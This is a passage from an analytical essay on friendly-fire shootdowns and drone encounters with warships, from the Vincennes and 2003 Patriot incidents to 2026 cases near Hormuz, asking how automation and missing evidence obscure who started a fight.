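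Rogers's theory was that the crew had mixed up two aircraft. Dotterway (1992) compared the tape data with the crew's recollections in a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, and agreed with him. Several operators had first followed the airliner as track 4474. The ship then used 4131 for it, and by 06:52 the number 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away. A sailor who still typed in 4474 would have read the wrong aircraft's figures.

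That second aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the false speed the Vincennes reported, but its height of 11,900 feet does not match the false height. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up over the data link between ships. Dotterway concluded that failing to tell the two aircraft apart mattered more than stress. Her work relied on the unclassified report, Senate testimony and interviews with Rogers, so it cannot settle the matter. The tapes cannot settle it completely either, because the navy could extract what many operators did at their consoles, but not what the captain, his air-defence adviser or the tactical action officer did at theirs.

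### Who decided to fire

People, not an automatic mode, decided to shoot down Flight 655. At about 06:51 the Vincennes crew told the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that they meant to engage an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. Rogers held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He gave the order to fire at 06:54:05, when the aircraft was about 10 miles away. A sailor pressed the button that authorised firing, and Rogers turned a key.

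Neither of the ship's two automatic Phalanx guns fired. One was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with a hold on firing.

Less's approval added little protection because he had no live data link to the ship and could not check the report of an F-14. His approval therefore rested on the crew's mistake. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what the combat system displayed. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an F-14, and Crowe noted that the system's makers had never claimed it could recognise types of aircraft. But it had the aircraft's height, speed and civilian code right throughout.

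### Which mistakes mattered

As the report went up the chain of command, each senior officer added his own view. Fogarty found no negligence and recommended that nobody face discipline. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, agreed that Rogers had made the correct decision on the information he had, but rejected the blanket recommendation against discipline. He strongly criticised the air-defence adviser, who could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the display in front of him. Crist thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". He also ordered a change to the guidance that treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy.

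Crowe disagreed that the false reports of a dive were decisive. They began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided, and Crowe thought one more piece of information was unlikely to have changed the result. He did not consider the false military code critical either, because an attacker could transmit a civilian code as a disguise. By that reasoning, almost nothing the airliner did could have saved it except turning away or answering the radio. The tapes could prove that the reports of a dive were false, but not whether Rogers would have held his fire without them, because that depends on what he was thinking.

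Fogarty wrote that Iran must share responsibility because it let an airliner fly close to a gun battle. Crowe went further and argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility, "given the fact that the surface engagement was initiated by the Iranians". He treated this claim as established and based his judgement about the airliner on it. But the evidence for it was the helicopter crew's account and the sound of distant explosions, which is much weaker than the evidence for the airliner's height.

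### What outsiders could check

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, ordered its own fact-finding inquiry on 14 July 1988, according to its *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). Its investigators finished in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that they concluded the aircraft had flown like a commercial flight and that only one of the ship's radio challenges was clearly meant for it. They also found that the Vincennes had no way to listen to the airliner's conversations with air traffic control. The ship had sent some of its warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and had addressed several to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14".

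Iran complained that much of ICAO's inquiry was second-hand. The United States had given ICAO the declassified version of Fogarty's report, with hundreds of deletions, some of names and others of whole paragraphs. Iran argued that the investigators could not corroborate most of what remained and had often adopted it without attribution. It also objected that the Pentagon was the only source for their statement that Iranian boats took part in a surface action. ICAO's governing council thanked all the parties for cooperating fully.

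The American inquiry had gaps too. Nobody recovered the airliner's flight recorders, a failure Iran blamed on strong currents, and Fogarty listed the recorders and the wreckage among the evidence he had needed from Iran but did not have. The most independent evidence came from the British warship Beaver, which had picked up the American warnings on the international distress frequency and handed over its recordings. These could confirm that the Vincennes sent the warnings, but could not show whether the airliner's crew heard them or whether a boat had fired at a helicopter.

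In March 1989 the ICAO council deplored the "accidental destruction" of the airliner and attributed it to events and errors in identifying the aircraft. It did not condemn the United States, although Iran had asked it to. Two months later, in its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1989), Iran asked the International Court of Justice to overturn the council's decision, declare that the United States had broken two aviation treaties, and order compensation. The United States objected to the court's jurisdiction in 1991, and the court never ruled on the US legal defence of a mistaken shot.

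The International Court of Justice removed the case from its list on 22 February 1996, after the two governments agreed to end it, according to the court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*. Under the settlement, the United States expressed deep regret and paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. The families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others, up from the $250,000 and $100,000 that the United States had offered in 1989.

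By then the airliner's flight path was hardly in dispute, thanks to tapes that the United States had held and published only in part. How the gunboat fight started was still in dispute. The settlement came before any judge had questioned the helicopter's crew, heard from the men in the boats, or asked the US Navy for whatever its tapes contained about the boats' movements.

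## What do friendly-fire shootdowns show about machines that engage first?

The fight between the Vincennes and the Iranian gunboats remains disputed partly because the two governments never pooled their evidence. When a force fires on its own side or on an ally, investigators can usually examine both sides' records and question both crews. Once both sides accept who fired, neither gains by blaming an enemy. If investigators still can't explain the shot, the evidence they need probably doesn't exist, because no rival is withholding it.

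Friendly-fire cases show how a defender can come to fire at an aircraft whose crew meant no harm. They also raise the question of which side outsiders would have called the aggressor if the two had been rivals. The evidence is imperfect, because armed forces still have careers and weapons programmes to protect and often publish only part of what they learn. The defending crews were also at war and expecting attacks, so their error rates may not apply in peacetime.

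### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Just before midnight UTC on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, the British Tornado jet ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

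The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired. US Central Command concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

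The British board listed eight contributing factors. The last column below is an inference about who would have held most of the evidence for each.

| Factor | What the board found | Probable holder of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The Patriot software used broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not on the threat from Iraq | US Army |
| Rules of engagement | The rules did not prevent a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the system had classed as a missile | US Army |
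| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little training in spotting false alarms | US Army |
| A battery working alone | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery | US Army |
| The battery's IFF | Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used | US Army |
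| The Tornado's IFF | The transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | Royal Air Force |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners did not allow for the Patriot batteries when they wrote the procedures for returning aircraft | Coalition air command |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without a working IFF was misleading | Royal Air Force |

Automation contributed to the Tornado shootdown, but the crew fired the missile. The software classified the descending jet as a missile because its flight profile met the preset criteria, and the crew accepted the classification. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew had a minute to respond, which was enough time to fire but too little for them to question the classification, given their training and lack of a wider picture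 of the airspace.

The silent transponder mattered as much as the software. The board believed that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during its mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that did not always trigger a cockpit warning, so the aircrew may not have known to follow the procedures for lost IFF. The board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a factor, though loading them might not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power.

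The two countries' investigators shared information openly, and the British board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from witnesses of both nationalities. They agreed on who fired and why, but differed in emphasis. Central Command announced that the misidentification was due to the failed transponder and that it had found no negligence by the crew. The British board accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but criticised those rules and the criteria and training behind them.

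If Britain and the United States had been rivals, most outsiders would have called the Patriot's side the aggressor, because it destroyed an aircraft that had done nothing hostile. The Americans could have produced a genuine record of an approaching "missile" that did not answer. Britain, working alone, could have shown that the Tornado was on a routine descent and would have found the fault in its own transponder. But five of the eight factors were on the American side. British investigators could not have learned about the broad criteria or the missing codes unless the Americans told them, and might reasonably have concluded that the battery fired on purpose.

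### An F-16 fires at a Patriot

Within about two days of the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery south of Najaf, in Iraq. The aircraft's warning equipment had indicated that a radar was locked on to it, and the pilot thought the radar was hostile. The missile damaged the radar but injured nobody.

A radar warning receiver compares incoming beams with stored descriptions of known radars and alerts the pilot to a threat. It can detect that a radar is following the aircraft, but not whether the radar's operators intend to shoot. Public accounts don't make clear whether the battery was in automatic mode. Automation played at least some part, because one machine's tracking set off another machine's alarm. A person then decided to fire, perhaps remembering that a Patriot had just shot down the Tornado.

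This case would be harder to judge than the Tornado's if it happened between rivals. The aircraft fired first, so judged by the order of shots, its side started the exchange. But many militaries regard a radar lock-on as a sign of hostile intent, and states regularly argue over whether one took place. The battery's government would say that air-defence radars are meant to track aircraft. Both governments could be telling the truth, and complete recordings of the radar beam and the aircraft's alarm would not settle the dispute.

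### An F/A-18 and an order to get ready

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory review of how the Army had fitted the system to its operators.

Each Patriot battery had its own control station, and a battalion command centre coordinated several batteries. In the usual account of the shootdown, the radars showed an incoming ballistic missile, perhaps a false track caused by interference between Patriot radars placed close together. The command centre ordered a battery to bring its launchers from standby to "ready", intending to prepare for an engagement. But the battery's system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired at the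 supposed missile, and the interceptors hit the F/A-18 nearby. This differs slightly from Hawley's short description, in which the system misclassified the aircraft itself.

If the usual account is right, this is the clearest of the 2003 cases of a machine engaging first. The people in the command centre intended to prepare, and the battery crew carried out their instruction, but neither group decided to fire at that moment. The firing resulted from the combination of an order, an operating mode and a false track, and perhaps no one person had all three in mind.

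An investigator from the other side could easily misread the records. They would show a command from headquarters followed almost at once by a launch, which looks like an order to shoot. To learn otherwise, the investigator would need to know the exact words of the order, the battery's mode, and what "ready" did in that mode. A rival government that had just lost a pilot would probably call the launch deliberate before finding all that out.

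### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

Hawley reports that 18% of American Patriot engagements in the invasion were fratricides, the military term for attacks on one's own side. The figure comes from two mistakes in 11 engagements. In the other nine, Patriots successfully engaged ballistic missiles. The count excludes the F-16 incident because the Patriot was the target and did not fire.

With only 11 engagements, the percentage is very imprecise. If the engagements were independent and each had the same chance of error, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. But they were not really independent, since the crews shared software, training and rules.

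The share of mistakes also depends on how much friendly traffic the system sees. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in the public summary of its Patriot study that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. Let N be the number of friendly flights, q the chance that the system wrongly engages any one of them, and T the number of correct engagements. The expected share of mistakes is then roughly

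N × q / (N × q + T)

A very low error rate per flight can still produce a high proportion of wrong shots. With 41,000 flights and nine correct engagements, a system that wrongly attacks one flight in 20,500 makes two mistakes, or 18% of its engagements. To reduce that share to 1%, its error rate would have to fall to about one flight in 450,000. These figures are rough, because some aircraft flew past several batteries and others past none.

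The effect is greater in peacetime. If nobody attacks, T is zero and every engagement is a mistake, however good the software. An automatic defence in a busy strait may go years without firing, and any shot it does fire may still be more likely to be an error than a response to an attack.

The Board found three main weaknesses. IFF had performed badly, the different air-defence systems did not share enough of what they detected, and Patriot's software and procedures suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. In a passage Hawley quotes, the Board recommended moving towards "a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" and training crews on confusing scenarios that included events they had not been briefed on.

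Hawley's team had reached similar conclusions a month earlier. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence base at Fort Bliss, had asked them to explain how the branch reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. He worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traced that trust to decisions made years before the war. Designers had automated functions without working out which tasks remained for the crew or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and crew training never included the warnings. Crews practised routines until they were good at them, but had little practice in questioning the machine.

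This makes it less reassuring that a person approved the shot. Hawley counts human control as effective only when soldiers really make the firing decision, and "uncritical acquiescence" to the system's recommendation doesn't qualify. By that standard, the crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire but were not much more in control than the crew whose launchers fired automatically. Hawley warns against blaming them, since they did what the Army had taught them.

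The Army would presumably not want to give up the nine successful engagements. A crew that stopped to question every track would have shot down fewer friendly aircraft and perhaps fewer ballistic missiles. The Board's recommendation looks right for that war, which had a handful of missiles and thousands of friendly flights, but it might not suit one in which dozens of missiles arrive together.

More than two decades later, outsiders still have an incomplete view of these incidents because the Board's full report was classified, as were the inquiry reports that Hawley quotes. In one quoted passage, the Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

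### The Hessen and the Gettysburg

Two later naval cases do not seem to involve automatic firing. In one, on 26 February 2024, the German frigate Hessen, on a European Union mission protecting ships in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at a drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. Both missiles failed because of a technical fault and fell into the sea. The German defence ministry said that the crew had first asked allies in the area whether the drone was theirs, and that nobody had claimed it. The drone was reportedly on a separate American mission and not sending an identification signal.

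The crew had time to make enquiries, so it was almost certainly not relying on automatic mode, and the Germans have not reported that software misclassified the drone. The mistake appears to have happened because allies did not share information. If the drone had belonged to a rival state, that state would have had a strong complaint, because the frigate fired first at an uncrewed aircraft that had attacked nobody. The Germans could have answered that they had asked everyone they could think of, but an unanswered enquiry among allies proves little about a drone whose owner never received it.

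Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, after an attack by Houthi drones and missiles from Yemen, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile destroyed their aircraft. The second missile passed a plane's length or two behind another jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's 152-page investigation.

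The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. They thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the jets were labelled "unknown" rather than "friendly". The strike group's first sign of trouble came when its legal officer noticed friendly tracks where others had seen an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes afterwards.

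Faulty equipment contributed to the mistake. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, describes repeated failures of the ship's IFF and of Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on duty did not know the IFF was failing. A Navy officer told reporters that a related software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

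The Vincennes crew misread correct data, but the Gettysburg's equipment did not reliably identify the aircraft, and the crew took the lack of a friendly identification as evidence that it was hostile. In both cases, a person gave the order to shoot. The Gettysburg investigators judged that the captain's decision was wrong on the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

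Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes the investigators as finding the decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent". TWZ printed "responsible" instead of "reasonable". The difference matters because a claim of self-defence depends on whether the belief in an attack was reasonable. If the jets had belonged to a rival and the American government had published the investigators' conclusions, it would have had to defend the decision against them.

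The rival would also have pointed to the second missile, because two shots at two aircraft, about a minute apart, look much more deliberate than one. The Americans would have answered, truthfully, that the cruiser's crew believed the Houthi attack was continuing, but the aircrews could not see the cruiser's displays. A foreign pilot might not even have shared a radio circuit on which to tell the ship to stop.

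U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, too little backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. The press release does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis software, so someone who read only it would conclude that machines had nothing to do with the mistake. The longer investigation described the technical faults, but the Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions.

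### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the American air campaign against Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

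The term "air defences" suggested a ground-based missile system to many readers, and early rumours pointed to Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the losses to AI in its headline, although the article conceded that the cause might never become public. The comparison with 2003 seems to have been wrong, though it was an obvious one.

The day after the losses, TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft. The Journal cited people familiar with the initial reports. Videos supported this account. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes footage of the F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. TWZ could not authenticate the footage but thought it genuine, and believed the Kuwaiti pilot had probably used short-range heat-seeking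 missiles.

A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that the radar can lock on by itself and the system then displays a cue to shoot, but the missile leaves only when the pilot pulls the trigger. It is therefore unlikely that the machine engaged first, although ground controllers or a faulty IFF could have misled the pilot. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. Another analyst wondered whether the Kuwaiti pilot had attacked on purpose, which Newdick found hard to believe.

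Nearly seven months later, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. There is no good evidence that automation caused it. If an Iranian pilot had shot down three American jets at close range, hardly anyone would have considered whether it was a mistake. Central Command called the Kuwaiti shots a mistake in its first announcement, while the cause was still under investigation. It could do so because Kuwait was an ally and had acknowledged the incident.

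### When an enemy was available to blame

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman. This time the first explanations were of enemy fire. The Pentagon was treating the loss as a likely Iranian missile shootdown, according to a Washington Post report relayed in i24NEWS's *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (2026). Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency also attributed the loss to an Iranian missile and named the system.

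For a short time, an American assessment and an Iranian news agency both attributed the shootdown to a shot that Iran apparently never fired. Neither account independently confirmed the other, because Iranian media had a motive to claim a success and American officials had good reason to expect an attack. A week earlier, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had said they fired warning shots at an F-16 near Hengam Island, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *What brought down the US F-16 over Hormuz* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report.

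Over the weekend, Mehr withdrew its report, and Iran's military headquarters said another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake. According to press reports summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz*, American intelligence detected no flashes on the ground that would indicate Iranian fire, and intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking one another who was responsible. The jet also came down in Omani waters, outside the airspace Iran usually defends.

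On 6 December Central Command preliminarily attributed the F-16's downing to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft", according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). CBS News called friendly fire "confirmed" in the headline of *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), although the full investigation was still under way. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", according to *U.S. Military Reveals Humiliating Twist in F-16 Scare* (Verbalaitis, 2026). The new phrase does not distinguish a pilot's error from a computer's, and Central Command has published nothing to indicate whether automation played a part.

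The United States could correct itself within two days because it had access to the other aircraft's crew and records. If that aircraft had belonged to a third country, suspicion of Iran might have lasted much longer, and Washington might have retaliated for a missile that Iran did not launch. Iran's military said its account was based on air-defence data, but it released none. Until Central Command spoke, outsiders had little more reason to believe that account than the one Mehr had withdrawn.

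## Who starts a fight when drones and uncrewed vessels meet warships?

After the F-16 shootdown near Hormuz, investigators could ask the pilot what he or she believed when firing, but a drone has nobody aboard to question. Its operator may be hundreds of kilometres away, out of contact or unknown, and software may set part of its course. A warship's crew has the same problem before anyone fires, because there may be nobody who can answer a radio call and explain what the craft is doing.

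### Surveillance, a probe or an attack

On 3 February 2026, a few weeks before the United States went to war with Iran, an American F-35C shot down an Iranian drone flying towards the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, about 500 miles from Iran's coast. US Central Command told TWZ that the drone had "aggressively approached" with "unclear intent" and kept coming despite unspecified "de-escalatory measures" (*F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone*). The Iranian news agency Tasnim said the drone was on a lawful reconnaissance mission over international waters and had sent back its images before losing contact.

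Both accounts could be true. A reconnaissance drone has to fly towards the ship it is photographing, and a drone that has lost its link can't obey an order to turn away. But Tasnim didn't say when contact was lost, and it may have been when the F-35's weapon hit.

The drone was probably unarmed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US F-35 Shoots Down Iranian Drone near Aircraft Carrier*, and Central Command gave uncertainty about its mission as one reason for firing. Such uncertainty falls short of hostile intent, which requires an imminent threat. A crew might fire anyway, because a mistaken shot at a drone kills nobody. If only lives count, even a tiny chance of an attack favours firing. But most of the harm from such a mistake comes from the other government's response.

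A drone may also approach a warship as a probe, to find out how the ship defends itself. The drone's owner learns which radars the crew switch on and how close they let the drone come, and may learn the most if they shoot. To the crew, surveillance, a probe and an attack can look the same until the last minute or so.

The drone's flight path may not show who started the fight either. The Maritime Executive's *Fighter From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone* (2026) described a public track of an Iranian drone that sped up and dropped from 12,000 to 3,000 feet. A crew might have read this as the start of an attack, but an operator might also descend to get a better camera picture. The article did not establish whether this was the drone the F-35 destroyed, and it dated the flight to the previous day.

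Accounts differ even on the order of that day's events. Iranian boats and a drone also threatened an American-flagged tanker in the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command said this happened hours after the shootdown, but Air & Space Forces Magazine put it hours before. If the magazine is right, the carrier's crew would have had a fresh reason to fear an attack.

In the Red Sea, American crews facing attack drones could not always tell what a drone was aimed at. On 6 December 2023 the destroyer Mason shot down a drone that was heading towards it, but an official told Navy Times that the drone's intended target was unclear (*USS Mason shoots down another air drone in the Red Sea*, 2023). A week later the Mason shot down another while going to help a tanker under attack by the Houthis. A defence official quoted by Correll (2023), in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*, called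 this self-defence without saying whether the drone was targeting the ship. Another official told ABC News that the drone was "heading directly at it", but a drone flying at a tanker will also fly at any warship in between, and the Navy had not yet worked out whether the Mason was the target.

Officials can disagree about whether a drone was attacking a ship even when the ship's data is available to them. The destroyer Thomas Hudner shot down a drone on 15 November 2023. In TWZ's *U.S. Warship Shoot Down Of Drone Over Red Sea*, one anonymous American official said the drone was "definitely attacking" the ship, while another said the military did not currently believe the Hudner was the intended target.

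A captain cannot tell a craft's purpose from its type either. In June 2026 American Corsair drone boats helped rescue two helicopter crew members near Oman, and in July a military variant carried out one-way attacks on a base, according to the defence publisher Janes. An Iranian captain who saw a Corsair approaching in August would have had good reason to fire at it, whatever its mission.

### When nobody is aboard the target

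If a ship's crew destroys a machine and hurts nobody, governments can disagree about whether a fight has started. In June 2019 an Iranian missile brought down an American RQ-4, a surveillance drone with the wingspan of an airliner. Iran's ambassador gave his government's account in a letter that the United Nations circulated, *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (2019). The American account comes from a U.S. Central Command statement (2019), a Pentagon briefing, and the distance reported in The Times of Israel's *After downing drone, Iran at UN accuses Washington of ‘provocative act’*.

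| | Iran's account | The American account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 04:05 in Iran on 20 June | About 23:35 GMT on 19 June |
| Place | Iranian airspace near Kouh-e Mobarak, with coordinates | International airspace, about 34 km from Iran |
| What the drone was doing | Spying with its identification equipment off, despite repeated radio warnings | Reconnaissance after attacks on tankers the week before |
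| What the shot was | Self-defence under Article 51 | An "unprovoked attack" |

Iranian summer time was then four and a half hours ahead of GMT, so the two governments agreed on the time to the minute. They disagreed about where the drone was. A state's airspace normally extends 12 nautical miles (22 km) from its coast, so by the American figure, the drone was about 12 km outside the limit. Both sides published positions, but the reliability of those positions depends on the sensor records behind them.

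Nobody disputed who fired first, so the argument was about the shot's legal meaning. Iran invoked Article 51, treating the entry of a surveillance drone as an armed attack. That was a large claim, and Iran could have made a more modest one. According to Just Security's *Iran's Shifting Views on Self-Defense and Intraterritorial Force*, Iran had told the International Court of Justice in an earlier case that a state need not invoke self-defence to stop aircraft entering its territory. The article suggests that Iran's letter may have been partly a way to accuse the United States before the Security Council.

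The American position was just as broad. In a letter to the Security Council, the United States government (2020) called Iran's downing of the RQ-4 an "armed attack". US Marines had knocked down an Iranian drone that approached the warship Boxer in July 2019, and the letter described that drone as a "threat" to the ship. Treating the two incidents differently could be justified, because the American drone was 34 km from land and the Iranian one was close to a crewed ship, but this depends on accepting the American account of where each drone was.

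Seizing an uncrewed craft is harder to classify than shooting at it. In September 2026 American forces destroyed two small Iranian boats that, Central Command said, had tried to seize a Saildrone, a surveillance boat about 8 metres long that can operate by itself. *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (Toropin, 2026) also cites an Iranian report of an attack on two fishing boats that left several fishermen missing. Xinhua's *2 fishing boats targeted in drone attack off Iran's southern coast* (2026), citing the Iranian news agency Mehr, places that attack near Larak Island on the night of 14 September. The matching number of boats, approximate date and stretch of coast suggest that these were the same incident.

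The Iranian and American descriptions are compatible. A fishing crew could try to tow away an unattended boat for its salvage value, or the Revolutionary Guards could use a fishing boat to collect one. American forces had reason to expect the Guards. A few days earlier, the Guards had said they hit a Saildrone at the entrance to the strait (Naval Today, *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports*, 2026). An American official had denied that an Iranian video showed one burning (Barrett, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, 2026). Iran had also taken an American underwater drone, which Central Command said had malfunctioned.

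The two countries were already at war, so the incident did not begin hostilities. If it had happened in peacetime, Iran could say that its citizens had picked up a drifting object and that the American attack on them was the first use of force. The United States could answer that they were stealing naval property and that the handbook lets commanders protect designated property. It would have difficulty showing that the attack was proportionate, because several people were missing and the military describes the boat's technology as commercially available and not sensitive.

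The Saildrone's position would matter too. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Central Command Reveals Drone-Boat Presence Inside Iranian Waters* had reported that month that American drone boats were operating in Iranian waters. The Saildrone's legal status is also uncertain. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explained that the law at sea has separate rules for vessels and weapons, and that an uncrewed craft may not fit neatly into either category.

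### A company's boat near a Chinese warship

In mid-June 2026, 105 km off the Philippines, a small uncrewed boat got close enough to a Chinese warship to photograph it. The boat belonged to Seasats, an American company with some US military contracts. In an August 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the researcher Cory Alpert wrote that the encounter seemed to have happened independently of any military command.

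Seasats says its boats have photographed Chinese vessels in contested places three times, near Guam, Taiwan and now the Philippines. Alpert argues that the company uses these encounters to attract investors and customers, so it has a reason to seek more of them. Beijing has warned that close approaches to its navy risk escalation.

If the Chinese crew had fired, it would have been at a car-sized boat closing on a warship, which they might reasonably have feared was carrying explosives. The boat carried only a camera, and perhaps no government had sent it. China would probably then have accused the United States or the Philippines, and neither could have shown from its own military records what the company's staff had intended.

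Alpert thinks existing laws and doctrines assume that conflicts are between states or groups acting like them. That somewhat overstates the gap, because the rules on attribution of conduct cover private people acting for a state. In practice, the difficulty is getting the facts needed to apply those rules. An investigator would need the company's contracts and control records, and would need to know whether a naval officer had asked for the pictures. A company that sells to the navy and advertises its encounters might not want to release all of that.

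### Swarms, massed drones and lost links

When several drones are involved, it may be impossible to identify one that started the fight. The magazine European Security & Defence distinguishes swarms, whose members coordinate their movements and targets, from large numbers of drones launched together. When the destroyer Carney shot down 14 Houthi drones on 16 December 2023, Central Command called it a "drone wave", and the magazine saw no evidence that the drones were coordinating.

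In a simple wave, each drone follows its own route, and shooting one down does not affect the others. In a swarm, the remaining drones may spread out to fill the gap or take over the lost drone's target. A crew could sometimes tell the two apart by watching how the other drones respond to a loss, but only after firing.

Swarm software often gives each drone simple rules, such as keeping a set distance from its neighbours and matching their direction. A turn can then spread through the group without anyone ordering the whole group to turn. Suppose six drones fly in a line and each copies its neighbour's turn after half a second. If the drone at one end swerves around a bird, the turn reaches the other end in 2.5 seconds. A radar that updates every three seconds might show all six turning together, which looks like a coordinated attack.

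Massed drones that never communicate with one another can also turn together if they lose their control links. Designers have to choose a response to a lost link in advance, such as circling, climbing to regain the signal, returning to the launch point or continuing on a preset route. Drones from one maker may share the same response and waiting time, so a ship that jams them all at once may make them turn together. If the ship is between the drones and their launch point, those programmed to return will fly towards it.

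In the invented case, the destroyer's crew began jamming at 60 seconds and three of the six drones turned nearer at 75. At least three explanations fit:

- The three drones were flying separately, and each had a 15-second timer before it switched to its fallback route.
- They belonged to a swarm, one drone's timer ran out, and two neighbours followed it.
- The operators had planned an attack and programmed some of the drones to begin it if they lost contact.

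An order sent at 75 seconds is less likely, because the jamming was blocking the operators' commands. An investigator could not tell from the ship's radar data which of the three explanations was correct. That would require the fallback settings and any messages between the drones, but the gun may have destroyed the only copy of those messages.

The gun would probably have fired at the closest drone rather than whichever turned first. An industry executive told European Security & Defence that defenders often shoot the closest targets first and work back through the swarm, since the closest will probably do damage first. This order is sensible, but if the remaining drones then move closer together, the ship's crew may mistake the movement for a counterattack.

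The person who chose the fallback route still bears some responsibility. They chose before launch a route that takes drones towards a foreign warship when they lose contact, much as the captain chose to leave the gun in automatic mode. A 1907 convention that UNIDIR describes is an old precedent for requiring a safer fallback, since it requires free-floating mines to disable themselves within an hour of release.

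### How two defensive systems can escalate

The destroyer's crew chose to jam the drones. If both sides had left such choices to software, the exchange could have developed without anyone deciding any step at the time. In another invented case, an uncrewed boat escorting a warship meets a coastal state's uncrewed patrol boat.

| Preset rule | Why its designers thought it defensive | What the other side detects |
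|---|---|---|
| The escort moves between the warship and any unknown craft | It shields the crew | A boat heading straight for the patrol boat |
| The patrol boat locks its radar on to anything closing with it | It avoids being surprised | A radar lock-on, often the last step before firing |
| The escort jams any radar that locks on to it | It spoils the other side's aim | A loss of radar just as an unknown boat closes in |
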